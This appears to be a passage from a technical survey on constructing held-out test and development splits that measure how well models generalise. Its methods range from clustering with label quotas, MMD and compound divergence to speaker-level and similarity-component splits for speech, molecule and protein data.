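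A coarse representation also brings back the problem of ties. Of the 1,000 words in the previous section, 420 had two morphemes. If the number of morphemes is the only feature and the centre is one of those words, the other 419 are at distance zero from it. A test set of 400 would be an arbitrary selection from these 420 words, and the other 20 would go into the training set.

The test set can be exactly the size wanted, because k, the number of neighbours, can be any number. A larger k removes more training data and increases the distance between the test and training examples. For example, if sentence lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 100 words, holding out the middle 10% removes lengths from 45 to 55, and no test sentence is more than 5 words longer or shorter than the nearest training sentence. With 40% held out, the difference is up to 20 words.

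The Wasserstein distance between the two sets is 25 in both cases, despite this change. The narrower test set has close neighbours in the training data, as do the randomly chosen lengths in the 2021 appendix. A large Wasserstein distance therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has to extrapolate.

The method ignores labels, so a neighbourhood of film reviews may be almost entirely negative. Cluster-based methods can keep the mix of labels fixed.

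Five test sets, each built around a different centre and containing 10% of the data, cover at most half of the dataset, and less if they overlap. If the scores differ between centres with a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of five has a standard error of about 2.7 points. More centres would reduce this error, but the model needs retraining for each one. The five scores are also worth reporting separately, because a model that does badly in one region of the data may still have a good average.

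The average score over several splits estimates how a model does when one random neighbourhood is missing from its training data. To get closer to a worst case, one can draw several centres, compute the Wasserstein distance between the two sides for each, and keep the split with the largest distance. With the six sentence lengths, keeping the most different of five splits gives a distance of 16.3 on average, compared with 12.46 for a single draw. One can then try to increase the distance further by swapping examples between the two sides, as splytters does for another divergence.

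Choosing a split by its Wasserstein distance is better than choosing it by the model's score, because the lowest of five scores is partly low by chance. Choosing by distance also requires no training, so the researcher can try a hundred centres and train the model only once. However, the split with the largest distance isn't necessarily the hardest for the model.

Finding the neighbours of one centre requires computing at most one distance per text. For five centres in a dataset of 100,000 headlines, that is at most 500,000 distances, compared with about five billion for all pairs. Building a ball tree also requires computing many distances, so with only five centres it may be just as fast to compare each centre with every text without a tree.

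The time needed to compute each distance varies much more. Sorting two lists of numbers is quick, but the word mover's distance requires solving a small transport problem for every pair of texts. *word movers distance in python* describes it as computationally demanding and uses only 100 training and 300 test texts in its demonstration.

Computing the distance between the two sides is harder still when the texts have many features. With 90,000 training and 10,000 test headlines, a transport plan has 900 million possible pairs. Le, Fukumizu and colleagues, in *Tree-Sliced Variants of Wasserstein Distances*, note that optimal transport has computational and statistical drawbacks. They arrange the data in random trees, measure distances along the branches, and average the results over several trees. This is much faster because the Wasserstein distance has a simple formula on a tree, as it does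 on a line. To rank a few candidate splits, it may be enough to compare a random sample of 1,000 texts from each side, with the same sample size for every split.

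## Splitting by clusters while keeping size and labels fixed

A neighbourhood chosen by Wasserstein distance can have an unusual mix of labels, and this alone can lower the score. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The table shows its F-score for the hateful class on two test sets of 1,000 posts each.

| Hateful posts in the test set | Caught | Missed | Others wrongly flagged | F-score |
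|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 | 188 | 47 | 38 | 82% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 48 | 58% |

The classifier is equally good in both cases, but its score falls by 24 points because hateful posts are rarer. Several other methods also hold out groups of similar examples but fix the number of test examples with each label.

### Clusters with a quota for each label

*ClusterDataSplit* (Wecker, Friedrich and Adel, 2020) adapts k-means, a standard method for dividing data into k clusters. K-means puts each example in the cluster with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Clusters from standard k-means can differ greatly in size and in their mix of labels.

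Wecker and colleagues gave every cluster a quota for each label. They represented each text by the average of its word embeddings, so the clusters differ mainly in vocabulary. Their algorithm first places the examples that are much closer to one cluster centre than to another, because the choice of cluster matters most for them. Once a cluster has filled its quota for a label, the remaining examples with that label go to other clusters. The algorithm then swaps examples with the same label between clusters whenever this makes the clusters tighter. Each cluster serves in turn as the test set.

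They compared five such clusters with five random portions of the same data, using film-review sentences and patents sorted by subject. The table gives average F-scores, with the standard deviation across the five test sets in brackets.

| Dataset | Random | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 61,398 film-review texts | 94.9 (0.2) | 93.2 (1.9) |
| 6,458 patents | 55.8 (2.0) | 53.3 (6.1) |

The averages fell by only about two points, but scores varied much more between clusters than between random portions. On the patents they ranged from 43.3 to 61.3, and the best score was higher than on any random portion, so a cluster can be an easier test than a random sample. The lowest film-review score came from a cluster with many short phrases, and Wecker and colleagues note that people also find these hard to classify. Keeping the labels fixed removes one explanation for a low score, but clusters can still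 differ in length and other properties.

### SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT and CLOSEST-SPLIT

Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, clustered posts by the embeddings of a model that had already learned the task, which was to detect hate speech. Their method has five steps:

1. Set aside a random tenth of the dataset for later checks.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the task and take its embedding of every remaining post.
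3. Divide the posts into k clusters with k-means.
4. Assign whole clusters to the test set, aiming for 10% of the posts and the same label mix as in the training set. Add individual posts if the clusters fall short.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every k from 3 to 50, and keep the split that needs the fewest individual posts.

They wrote two algorithms for the fourth step. SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT takes its name from the subset sum problem, which is to choose numbers from a list so that they add up to a target. Here each cluster has one number per label, and every label has its own target. Suppose there are 1,000 posts, of which 200 are hateful, so the test set should have 20 hateful posts and 80 others. K-means has produced these six clusters:

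| Cluster | Hateful | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| B | 6 | 45 | 51 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| D | 62 | 195 | 257 |
| E | 35 | 240 | 275 |
| F | 15 | 260 | 275 |

Cluster C has exactly the right size, but 70 of its posts are hateful. Clusters A and B together have 18 hateful posts and 75 others, which is the closest any combination gets without exceeding a target. The algorithm holds out both and completes the test set with two hateful posts and five others, drawn at random from elsewhere. (Some datasets have clusters so large that no combination comes close.)

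With 50 clusters there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, but a program doesn't have to try them all. The version in splytters goes through the clusters one by one and records which pairs of totals it can reach. In the example, the hateful total ranges from 0 to 20 and the other total from 0 to 80, so it records at most 21 × 81 = 1,701 pairs.

The clusters that SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT holds out may lie far apart. CLOSEST-SPLIT instead holds out a single region, as far from the training data as possible:

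1. Compute the centre of each cluster.
2. Start the test set with the cluster farthest from all the others. If it is larger than the wanted test set, take the next farthest.
3. Add the nearest remaining clusters for as long as they fit.
4. Fill the remaining places with the individual posts closest to the centre of a held-out cluster.

According to the splytters documentation, the code that Züfle and colleagues released does the last step differently and adds the posts closest to the average of the whole test set.

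A more important problem is that the second and third steps check only a cluster's size. According to the documentation, a label can exceed its target "by a small margin", but nothing in these steps keeps the margin small. If cluster C were the farthest from the others, it would fill the test set by itself, and 70% of the test posts would be hateful instead of 20%. Anyone who uses CLOSEST-SPLIT should therefore count the labels afterwards.

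### How far the scores fell

Züfle and colleagues tested four models, all BERT or close relatives of it, on two datasets. One has 22,317 Reddit comments, 23.5% of them hateful. The other, HateXplain, has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, which annotators labelled hateful, offensive or normal.

On random splits of the Reddit data, all four models had an F-score of about 82% for the hateful class. Under CLOSEST-SPLIT, their scores were mostly between 0% and 25%. Flagging 23.5% of the comments at random would score about 24%, so the models were often no better than guessing. On HateXplain, the average F-score over the three labels fell by around 36 points, also to the level of guessing or below. SUBSET-SUM-SPLIT reduced the scores less, and its results on Reddit varied a lot with the random start of the clustering.

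To check whether poor training sets could explain this result, Züfle and colleagues tested the HateXplain models on a random tenth of the data that they had set aside. Models trained on the CLOSEST-SPLIT data did about as well there as models trained on a random split, so they had learned the task. However, the posts set aside came from the same dataset and were not a new sample.

A split built from one model's embeddings was also hard for the other three models, though usually slightly harder for the model that supplied the embeddings. One split can therefore be used to compare several models, at least if they are as similar as these four.

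Züfle and colleagues then looked for properties of the splits that correlated with a larger drop in score. An asterisk marks statistically significant correlations.

| Property of the split | Reddit | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between training and test posts | 0.24 | −0.51* |
| Length of the test posts | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Rare words in the test posts | 0.13 | 0.44* |
| Hate keywords under-represented in training | 0.47* | 0.32* |

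They conclude that no surface property clearly explains the difficulty on both datasets. Missing keywords correlated with difficulty on both, but the correlations of 0.47 and 0.32 account for only about a fifth and a tenth of the variation. Nearly all of these splits were very hard, so there was also little variation to explain.

A plot of the embeddings suggests another reason. In a HateXplain split made with the model RoBERTa, the test posts lay in a region where normal and hateful posts mixed. The model's F-score was 47% on hateful test posts, 38% on normal ones and only 12% on offensive ones, whose main group lay farther from that region.

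CLOSEST-SPLIT resembles adversarial filtering more than it first appears to, because the model that supplies the embeddings was fine-tuned on the labels of the same posts it embeds. The clusters therefore reflect which posts the model separates poorly. Embeddings from models without this fine-tuning didn't produce comparably hard splits. As with filtering, people may disagree about the labels of some held-out posts. Züfle and colleagues expect their splits to underestimate performance in practice, and recommend them for research, not for estimating how a model will do "in the wild".

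### Maximum mean discrepancy

CLOSEST-SPLIT tries to separate the two sides without computing a divergence between them. Napoli and White (2025), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, showed that one can maximise a divergence directly by clustering. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the distance between the averages of the two sets after a function φ has transformed every example:

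MMD(T, V) = ‖ average of φ(x) over T − average of φ(x) over V ‖

Here T is the training set and V is the held-out set. The kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are, determines φ. With a linear kernel, φ leaves the embeddings unchanged, and the MMD is the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets. For the six sentence lengths in the previous section (2, 3, 5, 8, 20 and 23 words), holding out the two longest sentences gives an average of 4.5 words in T and 21.5 in V, so the MMD is 17.

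A linear kernel misses any difference that leaves the averages equal. If the lengths are 1, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 19, and the test set is 1 and 19, both sides average 10 words and the MMD is zero, although the Wasserstein distance is 9. A Gaussian kernel detects this difference. It computes the similarity of two examples as e^(−γ · distance²), where γ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance.

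The link to clustering comes from an identity about spread. Let S be the sum of squared distances from each example to the average of its set, and let n be the number of examples:

MMD² = n / (n_T · n_V) × (S_all − S_T − S_V)

For the six sentences, S is 410.83 for the whole dataset, 21 for the four shorter sentences and 4.5 for the two longest. The formula gives 6/8 × 385.33 = 289, which is 17 squared. S_all doesn't depend on the split, and neither does the fraction if the sizes are fixed, so the MMD increases only when S_T + S_V, the spread within the two sides, decreases. K-means with two clusters reduces this same sum. With a kernel other than the linear one, the method is called kernel k-means.

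Napoli and White add the quotas as a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Compute how far each example is from the centre of each side.
2. Reassign all examples so that the total distance is as small as possible, while the wanted share of each label goes into the held-out set.

When the split has only two sides and the quotas are exact, sorting gives the same answer as the program. For each label, the algorithm ranks the examples by how much closer they are to the held-out centre than to the training centre, then holds out the top ones until the quota is filled. It also has to repeat this with the two centres swapped and keep the better result. The quotas can also cover groups. For example, if the data come from five hospitals, the algorithm can hold out the same share of healthy and diseased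 samples from each.

The algorithm may stop at a local optimum, where another pass would change nothing but a different starting point might lead to a better split. Napoli and White compared it with the algorithm of Wecker and colleagues, which only swaps examples between clusters. They ran both from 20 random starts on each of four datasets, and the results varied about 2 to 1,000 times less than with the swapping algorithm.

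Quotas limit how different the two sides can become. Napoli and White gave 8,000 sound recordings artificial labels and found that the MMD between the two sides fell from 0.221 with one label to 0.161 with 10 and 0.129 with 500, still far above the 0.001 of a random split. They suggest a limit of about 100 labels for this dataset, because with more labels the two sides differed less from each other than from the new data.

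### Same words, new combinations

Properties other than labels can also be worth keeping equal. To test whether a model can combine familiar words in new ways, a researcher needs to keep unfamiliar words out of the test set. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) therefore kept the parts of sentences similar across the training and test sets and made their combinations as different as possible. In their example, the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions recombine the same parts into "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?".

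They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds, and measure the divergence of each with the same formula:

D = 1 − Σ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of atom or compound k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. They set α to 0.5 for atoms, which treats both sets alike, and to 0.1 for compounds, which gives most weight to whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose two compounds each make up half of the test set, and one of them makes up 1% of the training set. Removing that compound from the training set raises the divergence from 0.13 to 0.46 when α is 0.1, but from 0.23 to 0.29 when α is 0.5.

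To build a split, their program starts with two empty sets and adds one example at a time, choosing the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes an example to avoid getting stuck. A maximum compound divergence split limits atom divergence to at most 0.02 and aims for the highest possible compound divergence.

Keysers and colleagues applied this to CFQ, a dataset of 239,357 computer-generated questions that a model must turn into database queries. Their splits had a compound divergence of about 0.7, compared with zero for a random split. Three architectures trained from scratch got 97% to 99% of the queries right on the random split and 15% to 19% on the new splits. These architectures are old, but the relation between divergence and accuracy is still informative. Across many splits, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy,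 while differences in length explained only 11% to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020) notes that the relation also holds for architectures designed to handle new combinations.

This link between divergence and model errors is stronger than in the experiments with Wasserstein splits or hate speech, probably in part because the measure targets one specific ability and little else in the data could vary. The method needs a record of the parts and combinations in every example. The program that generated CFQ kept one, but Keysers and colleagues thought a consistent record would be hard to get for questions that people had reworded.

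### Training on the rule and testing on the exceptions

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, did the opposite of balancing the labels within each cluster. Many datasets contain shortcuts. For example, if two questions share most of their words, they usually mean the same thing, so a model can do well by counting shared words. Reif and Schwartz call examples that fit such a pattern biased and the exceptions anti-biased. They removed the exceptions from the training set and kept only exceptions in the test set. They tried three ways to find them:

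- **Hard examples.** A model gives the correct label a low probability throughout its training.
- **Partial input.** A model that reads only part of the input, such as one sentence of a pair, gives the correct label a low probability.
- **Minority labels.** The example's label is uncommon in its cluster. Ordinary clustering tended to put examples with the same label together, which leaves few exceptions to find, so they used a method that produces more mixed clusters.

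They compared models trained on all the data with models trained without the exceptions, and tested both on the exceptions. With RoBERTa-large, leaving out the exceptions lowered accuracy by an average of 8 points for hard examples, 16 for partial input and 33 for minority labels. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same, the minority-label split reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 31.3%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The model still scored about 88% on the original test data, so it had not simply failed to learn the task, but had learned the pattern and applied it where it was wrong.

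The minority-label split can imitate a change in the relation between input and output, which a split based only on inputs can't. Within a cluster, similar inputs have one label in training and another in the test. But few real changes would remove every minority-label example from the training data. When Reif and Schwartz put back a fifth of these examples, about half of the lost accuracy returned.

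Because exceptions are rare by definition, the test sets are small. They had between 566 and 7,462 examples, usually 13% to 21% of the original test set. With 566 examples and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2 points, which is small compared with a 30-point drop. If the original test set has 500 examples, perhaps 80 remain, and the standard error rises to almost 6 points. Reif and Schwartz advise against the method for small test sets, unless one counts more examples as exceptions.

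### Choosing the development set

Anyone who builds a biased split must also decide where the development set should come from. Many projects use this set for two purposes. Van der Goot (2021), in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, points out that researchers usually train a neural network for several passes over the data and keep the version with the best development score. If they then compare designs on the same set, the scores are too high, because each design's version was chosen for its score on that set.

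Some researchers avoid this by comparing designs on the test set, which makes it unreliable sooner. Van der Goot counted the new models evaluated on test data in 100 random papers from a major conference. Half of the 2010 papers had fewer than four such models, but only a quarter of the 2020 papers did.

He proposes a fourth part of the data, the tune set, for deciding which pass to keep. This leaves the development set for comparing designs and the test set for confirming the result. For the final run, the tune set can be added to the training data. When he tried this with two parsers (programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence) on nine datasets, it often led to different settings but never to a significant difference in test accuracy, although his conclusion mentions a clear improvement for one parser. The main benefit is that the development scores are more trustworthy.

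His proposal doesn't settle whether the development set should resemble the training data. Napoli and White designed their clustering method to answer this question for models that will be used on data from a new source, such as tissue samples from another hospital. They argue that settings that work on a very different development set should also work under other changes in the data. They cite a bound from learning theory, which says that the error on the held-out data is at most the training error plus the MMD plus a constant. This is only an upper limit, so a large MMD allows a hard development set but doesn't guarantee one.

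They tested the idea on five image datasets and one of whale recordings, training 5,160 models in total. Each time, they held out one source for the final test and divided the others into training and development data. They trained models with different settings, chose the one with the best development score, and measured its accuracy on the held-out source. The last column shows the average over the datasets, on a scale where 0% is the result with a random development set and 100% is the result with a development set from the held-out source.

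| Development set | Accuracy on the new source | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.7% | 0% |
| Random, with blended examples | 75.2% | 10% |
| One whole source | 75.6% | 28% |
| Cluster, Gaussian kernel | 77.0% | 47% |
| Cluster, linear kernel | 77.7% | 55% |
| From the new source | 80.1% | 100% |

Clustering achieved about half of the possible gain. Its advantage over holding out a whole source was within the margin of error, but clustering doesn't require knowing which source each example came from.

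The split also changes the training data, which could itself have caused the improvement. To test this, Napoli and White kept the different training sets but chose all settings on data from the new source. Average accuracy was then 80.1% with the random split and 80.2% and 80.4% with the two clustered ones, so the gain came from the choice of settings. Holding out a whole source reduced accuracy to 76.9%, presumably because the model had fewer sources to learn from.

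The evidence that a larger MMD leads to better choices is weaker. A larger MMD was associated with better choices on five of the six datasets, but with worse choices on PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each correlation is based on five kinds of split, and only one of the correlations was statistically significant. Napoli and White also picked datasets and training methods for which a random development set left much room for improvement, so the average gain elsewhere is probably smaller.

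Keysers and colleagues chose their settings on a random split, although their test sets were very different from the training data. They were concerned that a development set with the same new combinations as the test set would leak information about the test, and that the model would then be good at one particular change its developers had already seen. This advice is compatible with Napoli and White's, although it sounds like the opposite, because it objects to development sets that resemble the test data, and Napoli and White's clusters don't come from the test source. The two recommendations do rule out the common shortcut of dividing one held-out cluster into a development half and a test half and presenting the result as performance on unknown data.

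If users will give the model the same kind of data it was trained on, a random development set is the better choice, as Napoli and White acknowledge. If the data will change in an unknown way, their results support using a cluster that differs from both the training set and the test set as the development set. If unlabelled examples of the new data are available, they suggest considering those examples when choosing the development set. In all three cases, the tune set can still be a random part of the training side, because the data used to decide when to stop training doesn't have to be the same kind as the data used to choose between designs.

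## When groups, near-duplicates or pairs limit the split

Someone who splits a dataset by clusters can increase the number of clusters, or add single examples when whole clusters don't fit. Other groups, such as the speakers in a speech dataset, are fixed by the data. A test of how a speech recogniser handles new speakers must keep all recordings of each speaker on the same side of the split.

### Too few speakers

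Suppose three speakers supply 46%, 31% and 23% of the recordings. Holding out one or two of them gives a test share of 23%, 31%, 46%, 54%, 69% or 77%. A 10% test set of whole speakers is therefore impossible, and no model can train on more than 77% of the data. The researcher could test on only some of the third speaker's recordings, but that speaker's remaining recordings still couldn't go into the training set.

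Finding the reachable shares is the subset sum problem from the previous section, with one number per speaker. Each extra speaker doubles the number of combinations, so 20 speakers give about a million. By the same argument as for ties at a threshold, some combination comes within e of the target if no speaker supplies more than 2e of the data. But speakers, unlike the values of a feature, have no fixed order, so one large group barely limits the reachable shares when the others are small. If one speaker supplies half of the recordings and 50 others supply 1% each, every whole percentage is reachable. When a large group has few others beside it, few shares are reachable. DataSplits' *Group-Aware Splits*, the documentation of a splitting library, advises against group splits when a single group dominates the dataset.

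### Speech recognition in five languages

Small speech datasets often come with a fixed test set of one or a few speakers. In *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2023) examined how much the result depends on who these speakers are. They trained the same kind of recogniser on Fongbe, Wolof, Swahili, Iban and an endangered North American language they call Language H, and held out each speaker in turn. They held out recording sessions instead for Swahili, because the data don't identify the speakers, and for Language H, because a single elder made all the recordings.

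For comparison, they made the same number of random splits, each with a fifth of the audio in the test set. The table gives word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest rates.

| Dataset | Held out in turn | Average error | Range | Average error, random splits | Range, random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
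| Fongbe | 27 speakers | 32.6 | 54.7 | 32.0 | 4.9 |
| Wolof | 18 speakers | 28.9 | 19.7 | 28.4 | 1.2 |
| Iban | 23 speakers | 16.9 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| Swahili | 36 sessions | 26.3 | 17.6 | 25.8 | 2.1 |
| Language H, checked transcripts | 17 sessions | 55.7 | 31.8 | 55.3 | 5.4 |
| Language H, rough transcripts | 34 sessions | 51.7 | 25.3 | 52.9 | 4.6 |

The error rate varied by 12.71 points between Iban speakers and by 54.74 points between Fongbe speakers. It also varied by more than 25 points between sessions with the same elder, so recording conditions or subject matter must affect it too.

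Scores should vary somewhat more when the test set is a single speaker, because it is smaller. A Fongbe speaker has about 16 minutes of audio, while a random fifth of the data has 86 minutes. The standard deviation over random splits was 1.05 points, and shrinking the test set to 16 minutes should raise it to about 2.4. The standard deviation over speakers was 12.99 points, so test set size explains very little of the extra variation.

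Liu and colleagues conclude that a single held-out speaker can grossly over- or underestimate a system's performance, and their results clearly support this. They also conclude that one random split adequately estimates the error on new speakers, because the average errors are so close. This is less certain, because holding out one of 27 speakers leaves about 96% of the data for training, while their random splits leave 80%. The extra training data may have offset some of the added error from an unfamiliar voice. In Iban, the average error was still 18% higher on held-out speakers.

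A random split also hides how much scores vary from speaker to speaker, because nearly every speaker is in both the training and test sets. That variation matters to anyone whose voice is new to the system. With only a few speakers, it is better to hold out each in turn and report all the scores.

Liu and colleagues also made six heuristic splits of each dataset, using thresholds on duration, pitch, loudness, number of words, number of distinct words, and perplexity (how unlikely the transcript is under a language model). Their adversarial splits maximised the Wasserstein distance between the transcripts. Most of these splits gave error rates within five points of those of the random splits, and in Wolof and Iban the adversarial splits were slightly easier than random. Fongbe was an exception, as every heuristic and adversarial split raised the error rate by at least 6.9 points. Holding out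 the transcripts with the highest perplexity was the other exception, raising the error rate by 13 to 21 points in every language except Language H.

### Chains of similar examples

Near-duplicates form unlabelled groups. *Lo-Hi* (2023), a drug discovery benchmark, reports that in ten common datasets, 48% to 99% of test molecules closely resemble a training molecule, depending on the dataset.

A strict remedy is to never split a similar pair between the training and test sets. The researcher picks a similarity threshold and links every pair above it. Each connected component, meaning all the examples that can be reached from one another by following links, must then go entirely to one side. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three must stay together, even if A and C have little in common. If one component holds 95% of the data and goes into the training set, the test set can't exceed 5%.

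Sometimes the components are small enough to allow a balanced split. *Pep2Prob Benchmark* (2025) links peptides (short chains of amino acids) that begin or end with the same six amino acids. It then takes the resulting components from largest to smallest and adds each to whichever of five portions of the data is smallest so far. This produces five balanced portions, which would be impossible if one component held well over a fifth of the peptides.

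A giant component can arise from surprisingly few links. If links fall at random and each example has c of them on average, the share S of a large dataset in the largest component satisfies this equation:

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

When c, the average number of links per example, is below 1, the only solution is S = 0, so no component holds a noticeable share of the data. When c is 3, the largest component holds 94% of the data. c also grows with the dataset. If one pair in 20,000 is similar, c is 0.5 in a dataset of 10,000 examples and 3 in a dataset of 60,000. Real similarities are less evenly spread than random links, so the figures will differ, but a similarity threshold that works on a small dataset can still fail on a larger one.

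This happened with the molecule library whose test set could not exceed 4.5%. Its rule links two molecules if they differ by up to roughly ten bond changes, and dates from when the public data held about 29,000 molecules. Oga and colleagues applied it to the full library, which is nearly eight times as large, and found that the largest possible test share shrank as they added data. In the larger of the library's two collections, it was only 0.84%.

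The molecules left for testing were also unusually heavy: a randomly chosen molecule from outside the giant component outweighed one from inside it 88% of the time. Small molecules easily fall within ten changes of each other because ten changes can replace much of their structure, while large molecules seldom have such close neighbours. A low score on this test set could therefore reflect the molecules' size as much as their unfamiliar structure.

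Combining two reasonable linking rules can also join most of a text dataset into one component. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, studied Doc2Dial, a collection of 31,602 passages from 488 government documents. The largest component held 1.31% of the data when they linked only near-duplicate passages, and 1.56% when they linked only passages from the same document. With both kinds of link, it held 98.80%, because a passage that two documents share connects all the passages in both.

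In MyFixit, a collection of repair guides, the largest component grew from below 0.2% under either rule alone to 41.64% under both together. In four other collections it stayed between 1.5% and 14%. Zheng and Xu included MyFixit because they already knew it had this problem, so two out of six isn't an estimate of how common the problem is.

It helps to count the components before choosing a rule. For a collection like Doc2Dial, one could keep each document whole and delete the test passages that have a near-duplicate in the training set. This removes a few passages instead of nearly the whole test set.

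### Discarding examples to make a split possible

A single example can hold a giant component together. Suppose a family of 1,000 proteins consists of two dissimilar groups of 700 and 299, plus one protein that resembles members of both. All 1,000 form one component, so no split exists. If the researcher removes that protein, they can train on the 700 and test on the 299.

Petti and Eddy (2022), in *Constructing benchmark test sets for biological sequence analysis using independent set algorithms*, used this idea to test programs that search for distant relatives of known proteins. No test protein could be more than 25% identical to any training protein. They compared four algorithms:

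- Cluster trains on the largest component and takes test proteins from the rest.
- Independent Selection puts each protein in the training set with a probability of 70%. Of the remaining proteins, it keeps those unlike every training protein for testing and discards the others.
- Cobalt takes the proteins in random order and tosses a coin to pick a side for each. If the opposite side already has a similar protein, it tries the other placement, and if neither works it discards the protein.
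- Blue works in rounds and favours proteins that rule out few of those still available.

(The original pseudocode for Cobalt checked each protein against the wrong side. Petti and Eddy (2023) give the right version in *Correction*.) All four algorithms then thin out the test set until no two test proteins are more than 50% identical.

Petti and Eddy ran them on families from Pfam, a protein database. They counted a small family as split if it had at least 10 training and 2 test proteins, and a large one if it had at least 400 training and 20 test proteins.

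| Algorithm | 12,340 small families | 9,827 large families |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Selection | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| Cluster | 19.1% | 14.0% |
| Cobalt, one run | 29.0% | 28.4% |
| Blue, one run | 34.4% | 30.5% |
| Cobalt, 40 runs | 55.9% | 50.1% |
| Blue, 40 runs | 59.8% | 53.6% |

Choosing carefully which proteins to discard makes many more families usable, and running a random algorithm repeatedly adds about as many again. Even so, Blue failed on two fifths of the small families after 40 runs, though some of these may have a valid split that another run would find. The algorithms had the most trouble with smaller families and those with many similar pairs, so a benchmark built from the successes over-represents large, varied families.

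Discarding proteins also affects what the score means. The discarded proteins tend to resemble members of both sides of the split, and such intermediate cases will also come up when a search program is in use. *Lo-Hi* likewise removes some molecules to make a split possible.

All four algorithms enforced the same limits, but their test sets differed in difficulty. HMMER, a standard search program, found the largest share of test proteins in the Independent Selection splits and the smallest in the Cluster splits. If a protein is unlike all others in its family, Cluster always puts it in the test set, while Blue and Cobalt do so half the time and Independent Selection 30% of the time. The ranking of the search programs stayed about the same, so the choice of splitting algorithm affects the scores more than comparisons between programs.

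### Pairs

Some examples are pairs whose members also occur in other pairs. A model that predicts how strongly a drug binds to a protein, for instance, is trained on measured drug-protein pairs, and the same drug may appear with many proteins. If both the drugs and the proteins in the test set must be new, a pair can go in the test set only if its drug and its protein are both reserved for testing.

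Suppose a researcher holds out 20% of the drugs and 20% of the proteins, and the drug-protein pairs are spread evenly. Then 4% of the pairs (0.2 × 0.2) have two held-out members and can go in the test set, while 64% (0.8 × 0.8) have none and can go in the training set. The other 32% have one held-out member and one training member, so they fit in neither set.

| Drugs and proteins held out | Test pairs | Training pairs | Mixed pairs |
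|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of each | 1% | 81% | 18% |
| 20% of each | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| 30% of each | 9% | 49% | 42% |
| 45% of each | 20% | 30% | 50% |

A test set with a fifth of the pairs therefore means discarding half of the data and leaves less than a third for training. The mixed pairs can still be useful as extra test sets. In the example, 16% of all pairs combine a new drug with a known protein, and another 16% combine a known drug with a new protein. If users will only try new drugs on known proteins, holding out drugs is enough, and no pairs are discarded.

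Linking all pairs that share a drug or a protein would avoid mixed pairs, but it risks creating a giant component. Zheng and Xu cite work on drugs and proteins by Guvenilir and Doğan, who merged several kinds of link and got a component too large to allow a split.

### Minimising similarity instead of forbidding it

Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, present a program for both single examples and pairs. DataSAIL allows similar examples on different sides but makes their total similarity as small as possible:

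L = Σ sim(x, x′) · κ(x) · κ(x′), summed over all x and x′ on different sides

Here sim is the similarity of two items, and κ is the number of examples in an item, which is 1 for a single example and more for a cluster. Each side must get at least 1 − ε times its intended size. The user can also require each side to get at least 1 − δ times its intended number of examples with each label.

Six examples in a row, each with a similarity of 0.9 to its immediate neighbours and 0 to the rest, form one component, so no split satisfies the strict rule. Holding out the last three separates only one similar pair, so L is 0.9. A random test set of three separates three such pairs on average, so its average L is 2.7.

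Joeres and colleagues prove that finding the smallest L is NP-hard. They show that a fast method for it would also solve a known hard problem, cutting a network into equal parts while breaking as few links as possible. DataSAIL therefore takes a shortcut:

1. Compute the similarity of every two examples.
2. Group the examples into a fixed number of clusters, usually 50.
3. Assign whole clusters to the sides with a standard optimisation program, so that L is as small as possible.
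4. Put each example on the side of its cluster.

For pairs, it clusters the drugs and the proteins separately and discards every pair whose drug and protein fall on different sides of the split. L does not reward keeping a drug on the same side as the proteins it occurs with, so the method can lose as many pairs as in the table above. Joeres and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for lost pairs.

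Standard models were tested on two sets of molecules and on LP-PDBBind, which has 19,443 measured drug–protein pairs. Splits with a lower L generally led to larger drops in performance relative to random splits. On LP-PDBBind, every model did much worse on the split where both the drugs and the proteins were unfamiliar than on any other split.

Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026), in *Addendum*, compared DataSAIL's splits with those that came with the datasets. They divided L by the total similarity in the dataset, which gives the share of similarity that is between items in different parts of the split. A random split into 80%, 10% and 10% should score about 0.34, because 1 − 0.8² − 0.1² − 0.1² = 0.34.

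| Dataset | Contents | Published split | DataSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSolv | Molecules | 0.323 | 0.141 |
| MUV | Molecules | 0.335 | 0.314 |
| LP-PDBBind | Drug–protein pairs | 0.448 | 0.428 |
| PLINDER | Drug–protein pairs | 0.068 | 0.025 |
| PINDER | Protein pairs | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Human "gold standard" | Protein pairs | 0.364 | 0.047 |

DataSAIL had the lower score on every dataset except PINDER. On 14 sets of molecules, including the two in the table, the reduction ranged from 6% to 56%. MUV had the smallest reduction, and its new split is barely better than a random one by this measure. DataSAIL always returns some split, but a dataset full of similar examples may not allow a good one.

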